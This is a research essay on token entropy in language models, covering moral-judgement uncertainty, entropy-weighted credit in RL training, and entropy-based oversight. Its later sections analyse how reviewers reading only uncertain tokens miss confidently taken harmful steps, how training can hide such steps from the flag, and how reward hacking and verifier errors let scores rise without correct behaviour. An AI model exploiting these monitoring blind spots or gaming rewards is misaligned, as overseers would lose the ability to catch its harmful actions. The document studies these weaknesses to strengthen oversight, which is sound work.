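If entropy marked value-laden decisions, a model should be most uncertain when a moral question has no agreed answer. Early evidence supported this. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models a choice between two actions in 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a dying parent end their life.

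They computed entropy over the two actions rather than over tokens, much as semantic entropy is computed over meanings. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones.

Scherrer and colleagues also asked each question in six forms, combining three wordings with both orders of the two actions. A model that always picked the first action would look evenly split if they averaged its answers over both orders, even though it was never uncertain about any single form. They therefore measured a model's average entropy within each form separately from its inconsistency between forms. Some models that seemed unsure about clear scenarios were mainly sensitive to the wording.

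In 2023, some models already had clear preferences even in the ambiguous scenarios, and GPT-4, two early versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 had especially similar preferences. Later papers have found such confidence in more models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used Scherrer and colleagues' entropy measure with GPT-4o, o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found their answers generally consistent. However, it repeated each question only six times, and its prompts instructed the models to take a clear stance. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared models with people on dilemmas about allocating a transplant. The people often declined to choose when the considerations were closely balanced, while the models' answers rarely expressed indecision.

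In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) measured probabilities at the token that carried the moral judgement. They gave eight models 78 dilemmas and asked for a rating from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). For seven models, they read the probability of each digit directly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose token probabilities aren't available, they estimated the digit probabilities from 20 answers per dilemma.

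Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer 98% of the time on average. With seven possible digits, its average entropy therefore can't exceed about 0.13 nats, far below the 0.672 threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least certain, averaging about 69%. If the most common answer had exactly 69% at a given position, the entropy there would be between 0.62 and 1.17 nats, depending on how the model divided the remaining 31%, so it could fall on either side of the threshold. GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max were highly certain and chose an extreme answer, 1 or 7, in more than 60% of the dilemmas. All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

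These digits are value-laden by design, and for several models they would fall among the low-entropy tokens. But the models may be less certain when choosing a word in the middle of a summary than when answering a direct question with a single digit.

### Certain verdicts that change easily

A near-certain verdict can still depend on how someone presents the question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models chose among five verdicts, such as "the narrator is at fault" or "no one is at fault".

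For 200 of the posts, the researchers sampled 15 verdicts from each model and divided the entropy of those verdicts by its maximum, so that 0 means the same verdict every time and 1 means an even split among all five. The averages ranged from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. One dissenting verdict in 15 gives 0.152, so even DeepSeek was fairly consistent. But the temperature was only 0.4, which would turn an 80–20 split over a single token into about 97–3.

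Entropy did carry some information, since the more a model's verdicts on a post varied, the more likely small rewrites were to change its verdict (correlations between 0.23 and 0.49). The predicted chance of a change was roughly double for the most ambiguous posts. Verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other person. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found something similar with Scherrer and colleagues' scenarios. Morally irrelevant additions shifted the probability of an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average in the ambiguous scenarios, and generally by less in the clear ones.

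A reviewer could therefore use entropy to find some of the contested cases, but would miss others because the correlations are weak. Low entropy is also weak evidence that a verdict is stable. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models and seldom changed its verdict when van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated the same question. Yet 39% of its verdicts changed when they moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put general instructions.

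Two models can also be certain of opposite verdicts. Pairs of the four models agreed on only about 71% of posts on average, although each model was nearly always consistent with itself. A reviewer with only one model's probabilities would see confident answers and miss many of the contested choices that comparing models would reveal.

Wang and Koch found that arguments can also change a confident moral answer. They showed each model an argument for a different point on the seven-point scale. When that point was two away from Qwen-3.7-Max's first answer, 80% of the probability that the first answer lost went to the answer the argument supported. On 17 factual questions, the same model did not move towards the wrong answer at all. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model can be much easier to persuade about a moral question than about a fact even when it is equally certain of both,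 so entropy alone wouldn't distinguish them.

### What a direct test would need

No study seems to label value-laden tokens in ordinary prose and compare their entropy with that of other tokens. Shen and colleagues come closest, but their labels concern risk and compliance in replies to adversarial prompts.

*LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) describes a tool for people who study texts closely, which colours each token by its probability and shows the alternatives. One button jumps to the positions with the highest entropy, and another jumps to "forks", which are tokens with a probability below 70%. The tool can do only part of the work needed here, because it does not label values, and a reader who relied on these buttons would miss value-laden choices at positions with low uncertainty, which the test must also include.

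Researchers could have an open-weight model write several hundred summaries of political disputes at temperature 1 and save its full probability distribution at each token. They would then sample positions across the full range of entropy. At each position, annotators from both sides of the dispute would see the sentence with the model's token and with a few alternatives, but not the probabilities. They would say whether they would object to one version and accept another.

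Finding the alternatives is the hardest part. Where the model is nearly certain of the next token, its second choice may be the same word typed differently, and the politically important alternative may have a probability of 1% or less. The base model could supply better candidates. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) identifies "safety tokens" by finding where the probabilities from a safety-trained model and its base version differ most. The same comparison might show, for example, that post-training reduced the probability of opening with the landlords' side from 40% to 1%. Other developers' models could supply more candidates.

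Annotators will disagree, and the researchers should report how much. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two annotators agreed on 66% of free-form replies when sorting them into the five verdicts. They agreed on 89% when they judged only whether a reply blamed the narrator. A simple question about which side a wording favours may therefore work better than a detailed classification of values.

The main comparison would be between value-laden positions and neutral ones matched for part of speech, word frequency and place in the text. Without this matching, value-laden words might have higher entropy only because many of them are adjectives and nouns. The researchers should also report two shares that are easy to confuse: the share of value-laden positions that are highly uncertain, and the share of highly uncertain positions that are value-laden. If a summary of 1,000 tokens has 20 value-laden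 positions, and 12 of them are among the 200 most uncertain tokens, those 200 tokens include 60% of the value-laden positions, three times the share expected by chance, but 94% of the 200 are neutral.

Labels show what people object to in a sentence. To test whether a choice changes the whole summary, the researchers would use resampling. The model would finish the text many times after each alternative at each sampled position, and readers, or a model checked against readers, would judge which side each completed summary favoured. With 100 continuations per alternative, the difference between two alternatives in how often the summaries favour a given side has a standard error of about 7 percentage points when both rates are near 50%, or about 3.5 points with 400 continuations. Testing 24 positions with four alternatives each, and 400 continuations of 300 tokens per alternative, would take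 about 11.5 million tokens per summary, so the researchers could do this for only some of the texts.

Noise would also make unimportant choices look important, because squaring a difference turns random errors in both directions into positive numbers. The researchers would need an unbiased estimator, such as the one Zhao and colleagues developed for mathematics. They should also report fork consequence as well as forking value, so that settled choices are not left out of the results.

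Even this wouldn't catch a slant that is the same in every run. To catch one, the researchers could borrow the résumé experiment's design and change one thing in the prompt. They might give the model two disputes with equally strong arguments, one in which the tenants want the law changed and one in which the landlords do, and check whether it treats the side seeking change the same way. If it favoured tenants both times with almost no entropy at the openings, position C would no longer be hypothetical.

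## Should training credit be concentrated on uncertain tokens?

In reinforcement learning, credit is the part of the reward that training assigns to each token. Giving more credit to uncertain tokens often makes models better at mathematics, although the gains vary with the model and with how researchers rank the tokens. The case for training values this way is much weaker. If a model opens nearly every political summary with the same side, its opening token has low uncertainty, so these methods would give it little or no credit.

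### Equal credit in GRPO

Most of this research builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and a program gives each solution a reward r of 1 or 0. The advantage of solution i compares its reward with those of the group:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

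Suppose the model writes four solutions and only the first is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. GRPO applies the 1.73 to every token of the first solution, including the commas, and makes them all more probable. It applies the −0.58 to every token of the other three, including any sound reasoning they contain. If all four solutions were correct, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

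Equal credit doesn't produce equal updates, though. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* derives how strongly GRPO pushes up the score of a token that the model drew with probability p:

push = A × (1 − p)

A token with a probability of 0.999 gets a push of 0.001A, while one with a probability of 0.4 gets 0.6A. The average of 1 − p over the tokens the model might draw is the fork probability. In the correct solutions that Zhao, Xie and colleagues measured, the fork probability was about 80 times higher in the most uncertain 2.5% of positions than in those ranked between 60% and 80%. GRPO therefore already concentrates its updates on uncertain tokens, and the practical question is whether concentrating them further helps.

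### Training on the top 20%

Wang, Yu and colleagues updated the model using only the most uncertain 20% of tokens in each training batch, a method known as the 80/20 mask. Their baseline was DAPO, a version of GRPO whose changes include skipping problems where every solution gets the same reward. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 base model on mathematics problems. The table shows percentage accuracy with all tokens, then with the top 20%.

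| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 66.6 → 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 61.4 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 53.7 → 54.2 |

The largest gain, 11.04 points on AIME 2025, is about three more problems solved out of 30. The masked 32-billion-parameter model's solutions to that exam also averaged about 11,800 tokens instead of 9,000, and the extra length may account for some of the improvement. Training on only the other 80% of tokens made the models much worse.

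The gain grew with model size, and Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to benefit from more exploration. Three sizes from one model family are weak evidence for a trend, but later tests also found that small models gain little. In *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, the mask averaged 47.9 against DAPO's 47.2 on a 7-billion-parameter model, and 53.7 against 55.1 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Those tests don't show whether the 11-point gain would recur at 32 billion parameters.

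*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a random 20% of tokens recovered 97.8% of the accuracy of training on all tokens. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base, the average over four benchmarks was 34.39 with all tokens, 34.35 with only high-entropy tokens and 33.70 with a random 20%. These differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which was about a point. A model that learns well from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy is therefore weak evidence that those tokens are special. Wang, Yu and colleagues have stronger evidence, because their larger models did better when trained only on those tokens than on all tokens.

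Akgül and colleagues give another reason to expect uncertain tokens to matter. At every position in base models' answers to mathematics problems, they compared the base model's top-ranked next token with that of a version trained by reinforcement learning. In four pairs of models, the two disagreed at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the base model's entropy there was about 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. The trained model's first choice was nearly always among the base model's top five.

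Akgül and colleagues then had the base model write new answers and substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. As expected, this reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, because both models always picked their top token and the corrected text was therefore the trained model's own answer. In a more informative test, they made the substitution only where the base model's entropy exceeded a threshold. This matched the trained model's accuracy in one pair, came close in another, and improved on the base model in the remaining two. Most of the useful changes in these models were thus at uncertain positions.

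### Right and wrong solutions

Entropy doesn't indicate whether training should raise or lower a token's probability. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* therefore divides tokens into four groups, by whether their entropy is above or below average and whether the solution containing them is right or wrong. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each group separately and tested it on AIME 2024.

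Training on the confident tokens of correct solutions produced quick early progress and then stalled. It took 5.5 times as many steps as training on the uncertain tokens of correct solutions to reach the same average accuracy. It also made the model's outputs less varied, so the model solved fewer problems than the base model when given 256 attempts at each. In wrong solutions, penalising the uncertain tokens worked about 1.5 times as fast as penalising the confident ones.

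These results led to a method called HAPO, which increases the size of the advantage for tokens of above-average entropy and reduces it for the others, without changing its sign. With the paper's settings, a token's credit changes by at most 10%. HAPO averaged 48.6 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 57.0 on the smaller one, ahead of DAPO and the mask. When the researchers switched off the adjustment for one of the four groups at a time, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell to between 47.2 and 48.1. It fell most when they switched it off for either of the two groups of uncertain tokens, but all these differences are small.

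Wang, Xu and colleagues select tokens by function instead. Their method, HICRA, raises each planning token's advantage by 20% of its absolute value. In the four-solution example, a planning token's advantage would rise from 1.73 to 2.08 in the correct solution and from −0.58 to −0.46 in a wrong one, so HICRA still penalises planning tokens in wrong solutions, but less than other tokens. Compared with GRPO, HICRA raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 68.5% to 73.1% on AIME 2024 and from 60.0% to 65.1% on AIME 2025. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it improved four of six benchmark scores slightly and lowered the other two.

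They also tested a method that rewards higher entropy at every token. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.4% with this method, 77.6% with GRPO and 80.2% with HICRA. Raising entropy everywhere is therefore not a substitute for finding the tokens that matter. HICRA's lighter penalty for failed plans would be a drawback when training a model's conduct, because the plan itself may be wrong. For example, a model that planned to blackmail someone would get a weaker correction for the plan than for the rest of the text.

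### Ranking tokens within each solution

CreditFilter, the method of Zhao, Xie and colleagues, ranks the tokens in each solution from highest to lowest entropy and smoothly reduces their credit down the ranking. In a correct solution, a token a tenth of the way down gets half the top token's credit, one a fifth of the way down gets a quarter, and no token gets less than a tenth of the top token's credit. In wrong solutions, the credit falls more slowly but has no minimum. CreditFilter also reduces the credit for correct solutions to problems that the model already solves most of the time.

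Over three training runs on Qwen3-8B-Base, CreditFilter beat DAPO by an average of 7.7 points on MATH500, 10.5 on AIME 2024 and 9.1 on AIME 2025. On MATH500, DAPO's scores varied widely between runs (standard deviation 10.7 points), and the median gain was only about 5 points. The AIME results were more consistent, with the worst CreditFilter run beating the best DAPO run on both exams. CreditFilter's solutions were longer, so it trained on about twice as many tokens, but it was still ahead when the researchers compared the methods at equal numbers of training tokens.

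The table shows what happened when training selected or ranked the tokens differently. Each row is one training run, and the scores are percentages averaged over three late points in training.

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAPO, equal credit | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| Top 20%, ranked across the batch | 74.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Top 20%, ranked within each solution | 82.5 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
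| 80/20 mask, original training script | 82.7 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| CreditFilter | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| CreditFilter, random ranking | 84.9 | 25.5 | 21.7 |
| CreditFilter, reversed ranking | 69.4 | 17.6 | 11.9 |

Ranking tokens across the batch probably does harm because it moves credit from one solution to another. Suppose a batch contains a correct solution of 100 tokens and a wrong solution of 400 tokens, 100 of which are more uncertain than any token in the correct one. Those 100 tokens would make up the top 20% of the batch, so the model would learn only what to avoid. Ranking within each solution would keep 20 tokens from the correct one and 80 from the wrong one.

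But the original mask also ranks tokens across the batch, and it beat DAPO on both AIME exams with Wang, Yu and colleagues' own training script. The same selection rule can therefore help or hurt depending on the other training settings, so it is hard to interpret a comparison in which a team tests a rival method with the team's own settings.

The random and reversed rankings are the best evidence that entropy itself carries useful information. Both keep the same spread of credit but assign it to different tokens. With the random ranking, most of the gain disappears. With the reversed ranking, which favours the most confident tokens, the model's entropy collapsed to 0.01 nats and its accuracy fell below DAPO's. These are single runs on one model, but the differences on AIME 2024 are large and in the expected order.

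### Useful signal in confident tokens

A model can also learn from confident tokens. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration*, looked for stretches of low-entropy text that recur across a model's solutions to a problem. Some occurred only in wrong solutions, including a calculation the model kept repeating without making progress. Their method, LESS, gives no credit to stretches that occur in both correct and wrong solutions. It rewards those found only in correct solutions and penalises those found only in wrong ones, more strongly the more often they recur. Uncertain tokens keep their usual credit. LESS scored higher on average than both GRPO and the 80/20 mask on all three Qwen2.5 models tested.

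Li, Wu and colleagues used attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over the earlier text when it writes a token. Its correlation with token entropy is weak (−0.19). Training on the 20% of tokens with the most focused attention was stable but averaged only 31.72, below the 34.39 for all tokens. Training on the 20% with the most diffuse attention failed in five of eight runs, though the other three did unusually well on AIME. The best results, up to 37.40, came from training on all tokens while gradually shifting weight from those with focused attention to those with diffuse attention.

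Masking gives another ranking. *Beyond Uniform Credit* masks spans of reasoning and gives more credit to those whose absence makes the correct answer less likely. Chains of calculation were 11 times as common among the most critical spans as among the least critical. Weighting tokens this way raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.8 to 1.1 points in three small models, although only one of these gains was statistically significant. Reversing the weights lowered accuracy in all three.

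Some words that often have high entropy may even deserve less credit. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* cuts the credit of tokens such as "Wait", "But" and "Therefore" by up to 20%, because their probabilities shift most when the prompt includes a verdict on the solution. With this change, Qwen3-1.7B reached 43.6% accuracy on AIME 2025, compared with 36.7% under GRPO. But giving the same tokens up to 20% more credit also beat GRPO, so the gain can't come entirely from identifying which tokens deserve credit.

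These papers used different models, baselines and training settings, so their gains can't be ranked. They do show that entropy is one of several useful signals, and that discarding every confident token can lose information.

### Rewards for answers and rewards for conduct

All these methods divide up a reward without changing what it measures. In the mathematics experiments, the reward measures whether the final answer is right, so if a solution reaches the right answer through an invented fact, the tokens stating that fact get positive credit too.

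*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses training that is meant to reward correct answers but uses a checking program that accepts some incorrect ones. It shows when the reward can rise while correctness falls, and that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect these errors. Its remedy requires additional feedback from audits. The problem is likely to be worse for political summaries, which have no answer key. If the judge scoring the summaries doesn't notice a slant, changing how credit is divided among tokens won't correct it.

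Developers can train a model's conduct by scoring whole responses, using either people or a reward model that imitates their judgements. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that a single score at the end pushes most tokens in the same direction. A few tokens or patterns that strongly affect the reward model can then dominate training, which raises the risk of reward hacking, where the trained model earns a higher score without doing what people wanted. Better token-level credit might reduce that risk, but only if it identified the tokens responsible for the conduct.

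### Why a confident habit is hard to correct

Suppose developers notice that a model opens 99% of its rent-control summaries with the tenants' side, as at position C. To correct this, they use GRPO with groups of eight summaries and give a reward of 1 for opening with the landlords' side and 0 otherwise. About 92% of the groups would contain no landlord-first summary. The model would learn nothing from those groups, because all eight rewards would be equal.

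When one of the eight summaries opens with the landlords, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The upward push on the landlord-first opening is 2.65 × 0.99, or 2.62. The downward push from each tenant-first opening is 0.38 × 0.01, or 0.004, so nearly all the correction comes from the rare landlord-first summary. Averaged over many groups, the correction is about 18 times weaker than it would be if the model were evenly split between the two openings.

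GRPO and DAPO also limit how much one round of training can raise a token's probability. With Wang, Yu and colleagues' settings, a round stops pushing the probability up once it has risen by 28%, which would take the landlord-first opening from 1% to about 1.3%. At that rate, getting from 1% to 50% would take about 16 rounds. The habit could change sooner, because progress on one dispute might carry over to others.

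The 80/20 mask would probably remove even this correction, because the opening has so little entropy that it would almost certainly fall outside the top 20%. Training would then ignore the opening even in the one summary that got it right. CreditFilter would keep as little as 10% of the credit, while HAPO would keep at least 90%. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that masking all low-entropy tokens can make training unstable, and instead limits how far their probabilities can move. That limit protects skills the model already has in mathematics, but here it would protect the habit.

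Akgül and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since reinforcement learning seldom changed the model's top-ranked token at low-uncertainty positions. But they studied mathematics, where many of those tokens were presumably already correct.

Some methods target confident mistakes. In *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) argue that when training penalises all wrong solutions equally, errors it has mistakenly reinforced can persist and crowd out better alternatives. They therefore penalise overconfident errors more heavily. LESS similarly penalises confident stretches that occur only in wrong solutions. Both methods use GRPO-style comparisons, so they can correct a confident habit only if the reward counts it as a mistake and some responses in the group avoid it.

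### Preference pairs and demonstrations

Preference training doesn't require the model to produce the rare opening, because someone else can write the better response. Two recent methods distribute credit among the tokens of such responses, and they seem to follow opposite rules. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, train only on tokens whose probability is below the average for their response, and report better results than training on all tokens. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, treat high entropy as a source of noise. Their method measures how far training has moved each token's probability from the original model's, and gives this change more weight where the original model had low entropy.

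However, ConfPO's rule depends on the token's probability, while Se-DPO's depends on the position's entropy. If the preferred summary opened with the landlords, that token would have a probability of 1% at a position with very low entropy. ConfPO would select it, and Se-DPO would treat the signal there as reliable. A habit the model is confident in is therefore easy to find in preference data, provided the data contain the alternative.

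They often won't if the model writes both responses. Zhao, Wang and Wu sampled five responses per prompt from the model and had a reward model pick the best and the worst. Only about 5% of such sets would contain a landlord-first summary. Their results also concern general quality rather than values. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares responses, one Llama model's win rate was 50.6% with Se-DPO, up from 40.8% with ordinary preference optimisation. Its score on MT-Bench, another test of chat responses, fell from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10. Few studies seem to have tested token-level credit on moral or political choices.

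Demonstrations are the strongest reply to the worry about confident habits. When a model trains on examples of good responses, the push on each possible token is

push = q − p

where q is the token's share in the examples and p is the model's probability for it. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* derives this for training towards any target distribution. If half the example summaries open with the landlords, the push on that opening is 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49, and the push on the tenants' opening is −0.49. The correction is largest where the model is most confidently different from the examples, and it doesn't depend on what the model happens to sample.

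Wang, Yu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning failed on Llama-3.1-8B, which solved only about 1% of their training problems and often repeated itself. They then trained it on demonstrations, 10,000 correct solutions by a larger Qwen model. After that they could use reinforcement learning, although the model's AIME scores stayed low. This shows that demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it rarely produces, but the obstacle here was a missing skill rather than a settled preference.

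Kim and Kim's refusal experiment is more relevant to values. Training on only 256 harmful requests taught their models to refuse, but it also made one model refuse many harmless questions. Demonstrations can change behavior quickly and still teach a broader rule than developers intended. Likewise, training on summaries that always opened with the landlords would replace one habit with its opposite, so the examples would need the same balance that developers want from the model.

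Demonstrations also depend on someone noticing the habit first. Developers would have little reason to write landlord-first summaries unless they already knew the model almost never writes them.

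## Should oversight and interpretability concentrate on uncertain tokens?

People can read only a small part of what models write, and choosing that part by token entropy takes little compute. High entropy marks places where the model could easily have written something else, and reading those places helps reviewers catch some kinds of error. But a reviewer who reads only those places will miss any harmful step the model takes with confidence, so reviewers should also read some passages where entropy is low. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, must also choose which token positions to examine, and uncertain ones suit only some of their questions.

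### Reading 3,000 tokens out of 10,000

Suppose a model writes a 10,000-token response and a reviewer has time to read 3,000 tokens. Software flags the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy. If the planning-token share that Wang, Xu and colleagues found in mathematics also applies to this response, fewer than 300 of the flagged tokens are planning tokens.

That is still better than chance. More than half of all planning tokens were in the top 30%, so they would be at least 2.3 times as common among the 3,000 flagged tokens as among the 7,000 unflagged ones.

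The bigger problem is that nobody can judge 3,000 words such as "however" and "so" without reading the sentences around them. The mathematics solutions that Bogdan and colleagues resampled had about 29 tokens per sentence. At that length, this response would have about 345 sentences. If the flagged tokens fell at random, only about one sentence in 31,000 would contain none of them, so the reviewer would have to read the whole response. For the reviewer to skip three-quarters of the sentences, the software could flag no more than about 1% of the tokens. Uncertain tokens don't actually fall at random, and the reviewer would have less to read if they clustered in a few difficult passages.

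It would be more practical to rank whole sentences, for example by average entropy, and flag the top 30% for the reviewer. That comes to about 104 sentences, or 3,000 tokens, although the planning figure no longer applies exactly.

### Harmful steps taken with confidence

Suppose one sentence in a response contains a harmful step, such as a decision to delete a customer's records, and the model is nearly certain of every word. If each token has a probability of 99.9% and only one alternative, the sentence's average entropy is about 0.008 nats. The average for all tokens in Qwen3-8B's mathematics solutions was at least 0.16 nats, so this sentence would rank near the bottom by entropy.

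If the model wrote the same sentence in 100 responses, the reviewer could read 300,000 tokens and never see it. A reviewer who read a random 30% of the sentences would have a 30% chance of seeing it in each response, and a 97% chance of seeing it at least once in ten. Reading a random 1% of the sentences would still give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 300 responses.

Reading random sentences is much less useful for finding harmful steps that don't recur. Suppose 1,000 different harmful steps are spread over many responses. A random 30% of the sentences would contain about 300 of them. Reading the 30% with the highest entropy would find twice as many if 600 were there, but fewer than random reading if only 200 were.

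Nobody seems to have measured this share for harmful steps, and it probably depends on the kind of harm. In Shen and colleagues' data, harmful answers to adversarial prompts had higher average entropy than refusals, which supports the entropy ranking. The share would be close to zero for a settled slant, such as the opening at position C in the rent-control summary.

The reviewer could split the budget by reading the most uncertain 20% of sentences and a random eighth of the others, which also adds up to about 3,000 tokens. The reviewer would then have a 12.5% chance of reading a confident harmful sentence in any one response, and a 93% chance of reading at least one across 20 such responses. But the reviewer would skip most of the sentences between the top 20% and the top 30% for uncertainty.

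### What the alternatives cost

The table compares four ways to check the same 10,000-token response.

| Method | Cost | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most uncertain 30% of sentences | 3,000 tokens of reading | Places where the model could have written something else | Confident steps |
| Random 30% of sentences | 3,000 tokens of reading | Habits that recur across responses | 70% of one-off steps |
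| Whole text | 10,000 tokens of reading | Any step the reader recognises as harmful | Slants visible only across many responses |
| Resampling every sentence | About 170 million generated tokens | Choices that change the outcome | Slants that are the same in every run |

The resampling figure assumes 100 continuations, averaging 5,000 tokens each, from each of the 345 sentences. A person could read the whole text in about half an hour. A second language model could read it with far less computation than resampling requires, though it might have the same blind spots as the first. Either reader could still miss a gradual bias.

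Most of the computation in resampling goes to tokens where the probabilities of the possible answers barely change. In *Forking Fast*, only 21 of the 100 questions had a fork that shifted at least 20 percentage points of probability between answers. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a future method could choose more efficiently which tokens to resample from, as statisticians do when they design experiments.

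Entropy could help choose which positions to test, since a position where the model is almost certain has very little forking value. Testing two alternatives at each of 20 uncertain positions, with 100 continuations per alternative, would take about 20 million tokens instead of 170 million.

### Entropy as a first filter for errors

The software can also compute entropy before it draws each token, so it could stop an agent and ask a person for approval before the agent acts. Methods that compare several complete answers can't do this, and they use more resources. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) says these methods may need too many resources to be practical. It instead uses token entropy from a single response to detect hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact.

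Entropy seems best suited to finding errors that share a cause with the model's uncertainty. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) applies it to a GPT model that transcribes images of mathematical text. If a superscript is blurred or a minus sign is partly hidden, the model is likely to be both uncertain and wrong. The method therefore looks for local peaks in entropy, which show an editor where to check. A single score for the whole page would show only that it might contain an error somewhere.

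A political summary has no equivalent of the blurred superscript. A model can give "protect" and "restrict" equal probability when both words are accurate, and still write a slanted opening with high confidence.

Even for factual errors, the usefulness of entropy depends on the question. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) tested questions from different subjects and found that entropy identified wrong answers much better when a question needed little or no reasoning. The paper concludes that entropy mainly reveals missing knowledge. Entropy also worked better for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model than for a Mistral model, so a threshold or success rate from one model may not apply to another.

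Checking uncertain tokens is therefore a more promising way to catch harm from a lack of knowledge, such as a guessed drug dose, than harm from a settled preference. If a model can accurately describe both sides of a dispute but its answers consistently favour one, the preference doesn't come from a lack of knowledge.

### What people do with highlighted words

Flagging uncertain tokens helps only if it leads people to make better decisions, and two experiments with highlighted words found no such benefit. In both, the highlighted words were those with a low probability, a criterion closer to surprisal than to entropy.

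In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers code with errors, written by OpenAI's Codex model. The programmers saw the code with no highlights, with the least probable tokens highlighted, or with the tokens a programmer was most likely to edit highlighted. Highlighting the least probable tokens had no benefit over no highlights, but highlighting the likely edits helped the programmers finish faster and make more targeted changes.

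One of the paper's examples suggests why. The code contained a 1 where it needed −1, but the probability-based highlights marked a function name. Many names would suit the function, so any one of them has a low probability without being wrong. The same is true of the synonyms at position A.

To predict edits, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked nine other programmers to correct the code, with six working on each task. Each token's score was the share of programmers on that task who changed it. The participants in the main experiment worked on the same code, so the result shows how well such highlights can work when the predictions are unusually good. A general tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet.

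The same approach could work for political summaries. Developers could ask people on both sides of many disputes to mark the wording they object to, then train a model to predict those marks. The resulting flag could mark position C, because people might object to the order of the arguments even if the model was certain. Building it would cost far more than computing entropy, and it would reflect any bias in how the annotators were chosen.

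In a second, larger experiment, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026) asked 192 people to answer eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI model's written answers, half of which were wrong. A quarter of them saw each word shaded red according to how improbable it was. Others saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or no uncertainty information.

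Participants who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no uncertainty information. Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points both when the AI was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, these effects roughly canceled out, and accuracy with shading (64.8%) was not significantly different from accuracy without it (65.7%).

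Villavicencio and colleagues think the shading may have reassured people. If a model is confident even when it is wrong, most of an incorrect answer stays unshaded, and a reader could take the lack of red to mean those words are correct. Some participants said the shading showed them where to check, while others called it "visual noise".

Scores for each reasoning step didn't increase agreement, but participants clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches when they saw them, perhaps because they used the scores in place of outside evidence. Trained professional reviewers might respond differently. The participants were also looking for factual errors, so the experiment doesn't show how people would use such highlights to judge slant.

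### When training changes the signal

Some training methods act on entropy directly. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) uses it to shape the rewards for tokens and whole sequences. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) regulates the entropy that accumulates over a response to stop models from overthinking. Shen and colleagues rewarded low-entropy responses to make a model refuse more attacks. Nobody seems to have tested whether entropy still identifies the same errors after such training.

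Training can make a harmful step both more likely and less uncertain, which is a reason to doubt that oversight and interpretability should concentrate on uncertain tokens. Suppose a model takes a harmful step half the time, so the entropy is 1 bit. Training that rewards low entropy could reduce the probability of that step to 1% or raise it to 99%, and the entropy would fall to 0.08 bits in both cases. Only the rest of the training objective determines which happens. If the probability rises to 99%, the model takes the harmful step nearly twice as often, but the entropy is now too low to flag it.

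The flag could lose its value even if developers never train on entropy itself. Suppose reviewers use it to find 600 of 1,000 harmful steps, and developers train the model until it no longer takes those 600. The remaining 400 are all at confident positions, so the flag would find none of them and, judging by the reviewers' reports, the problem would seem to be gone.

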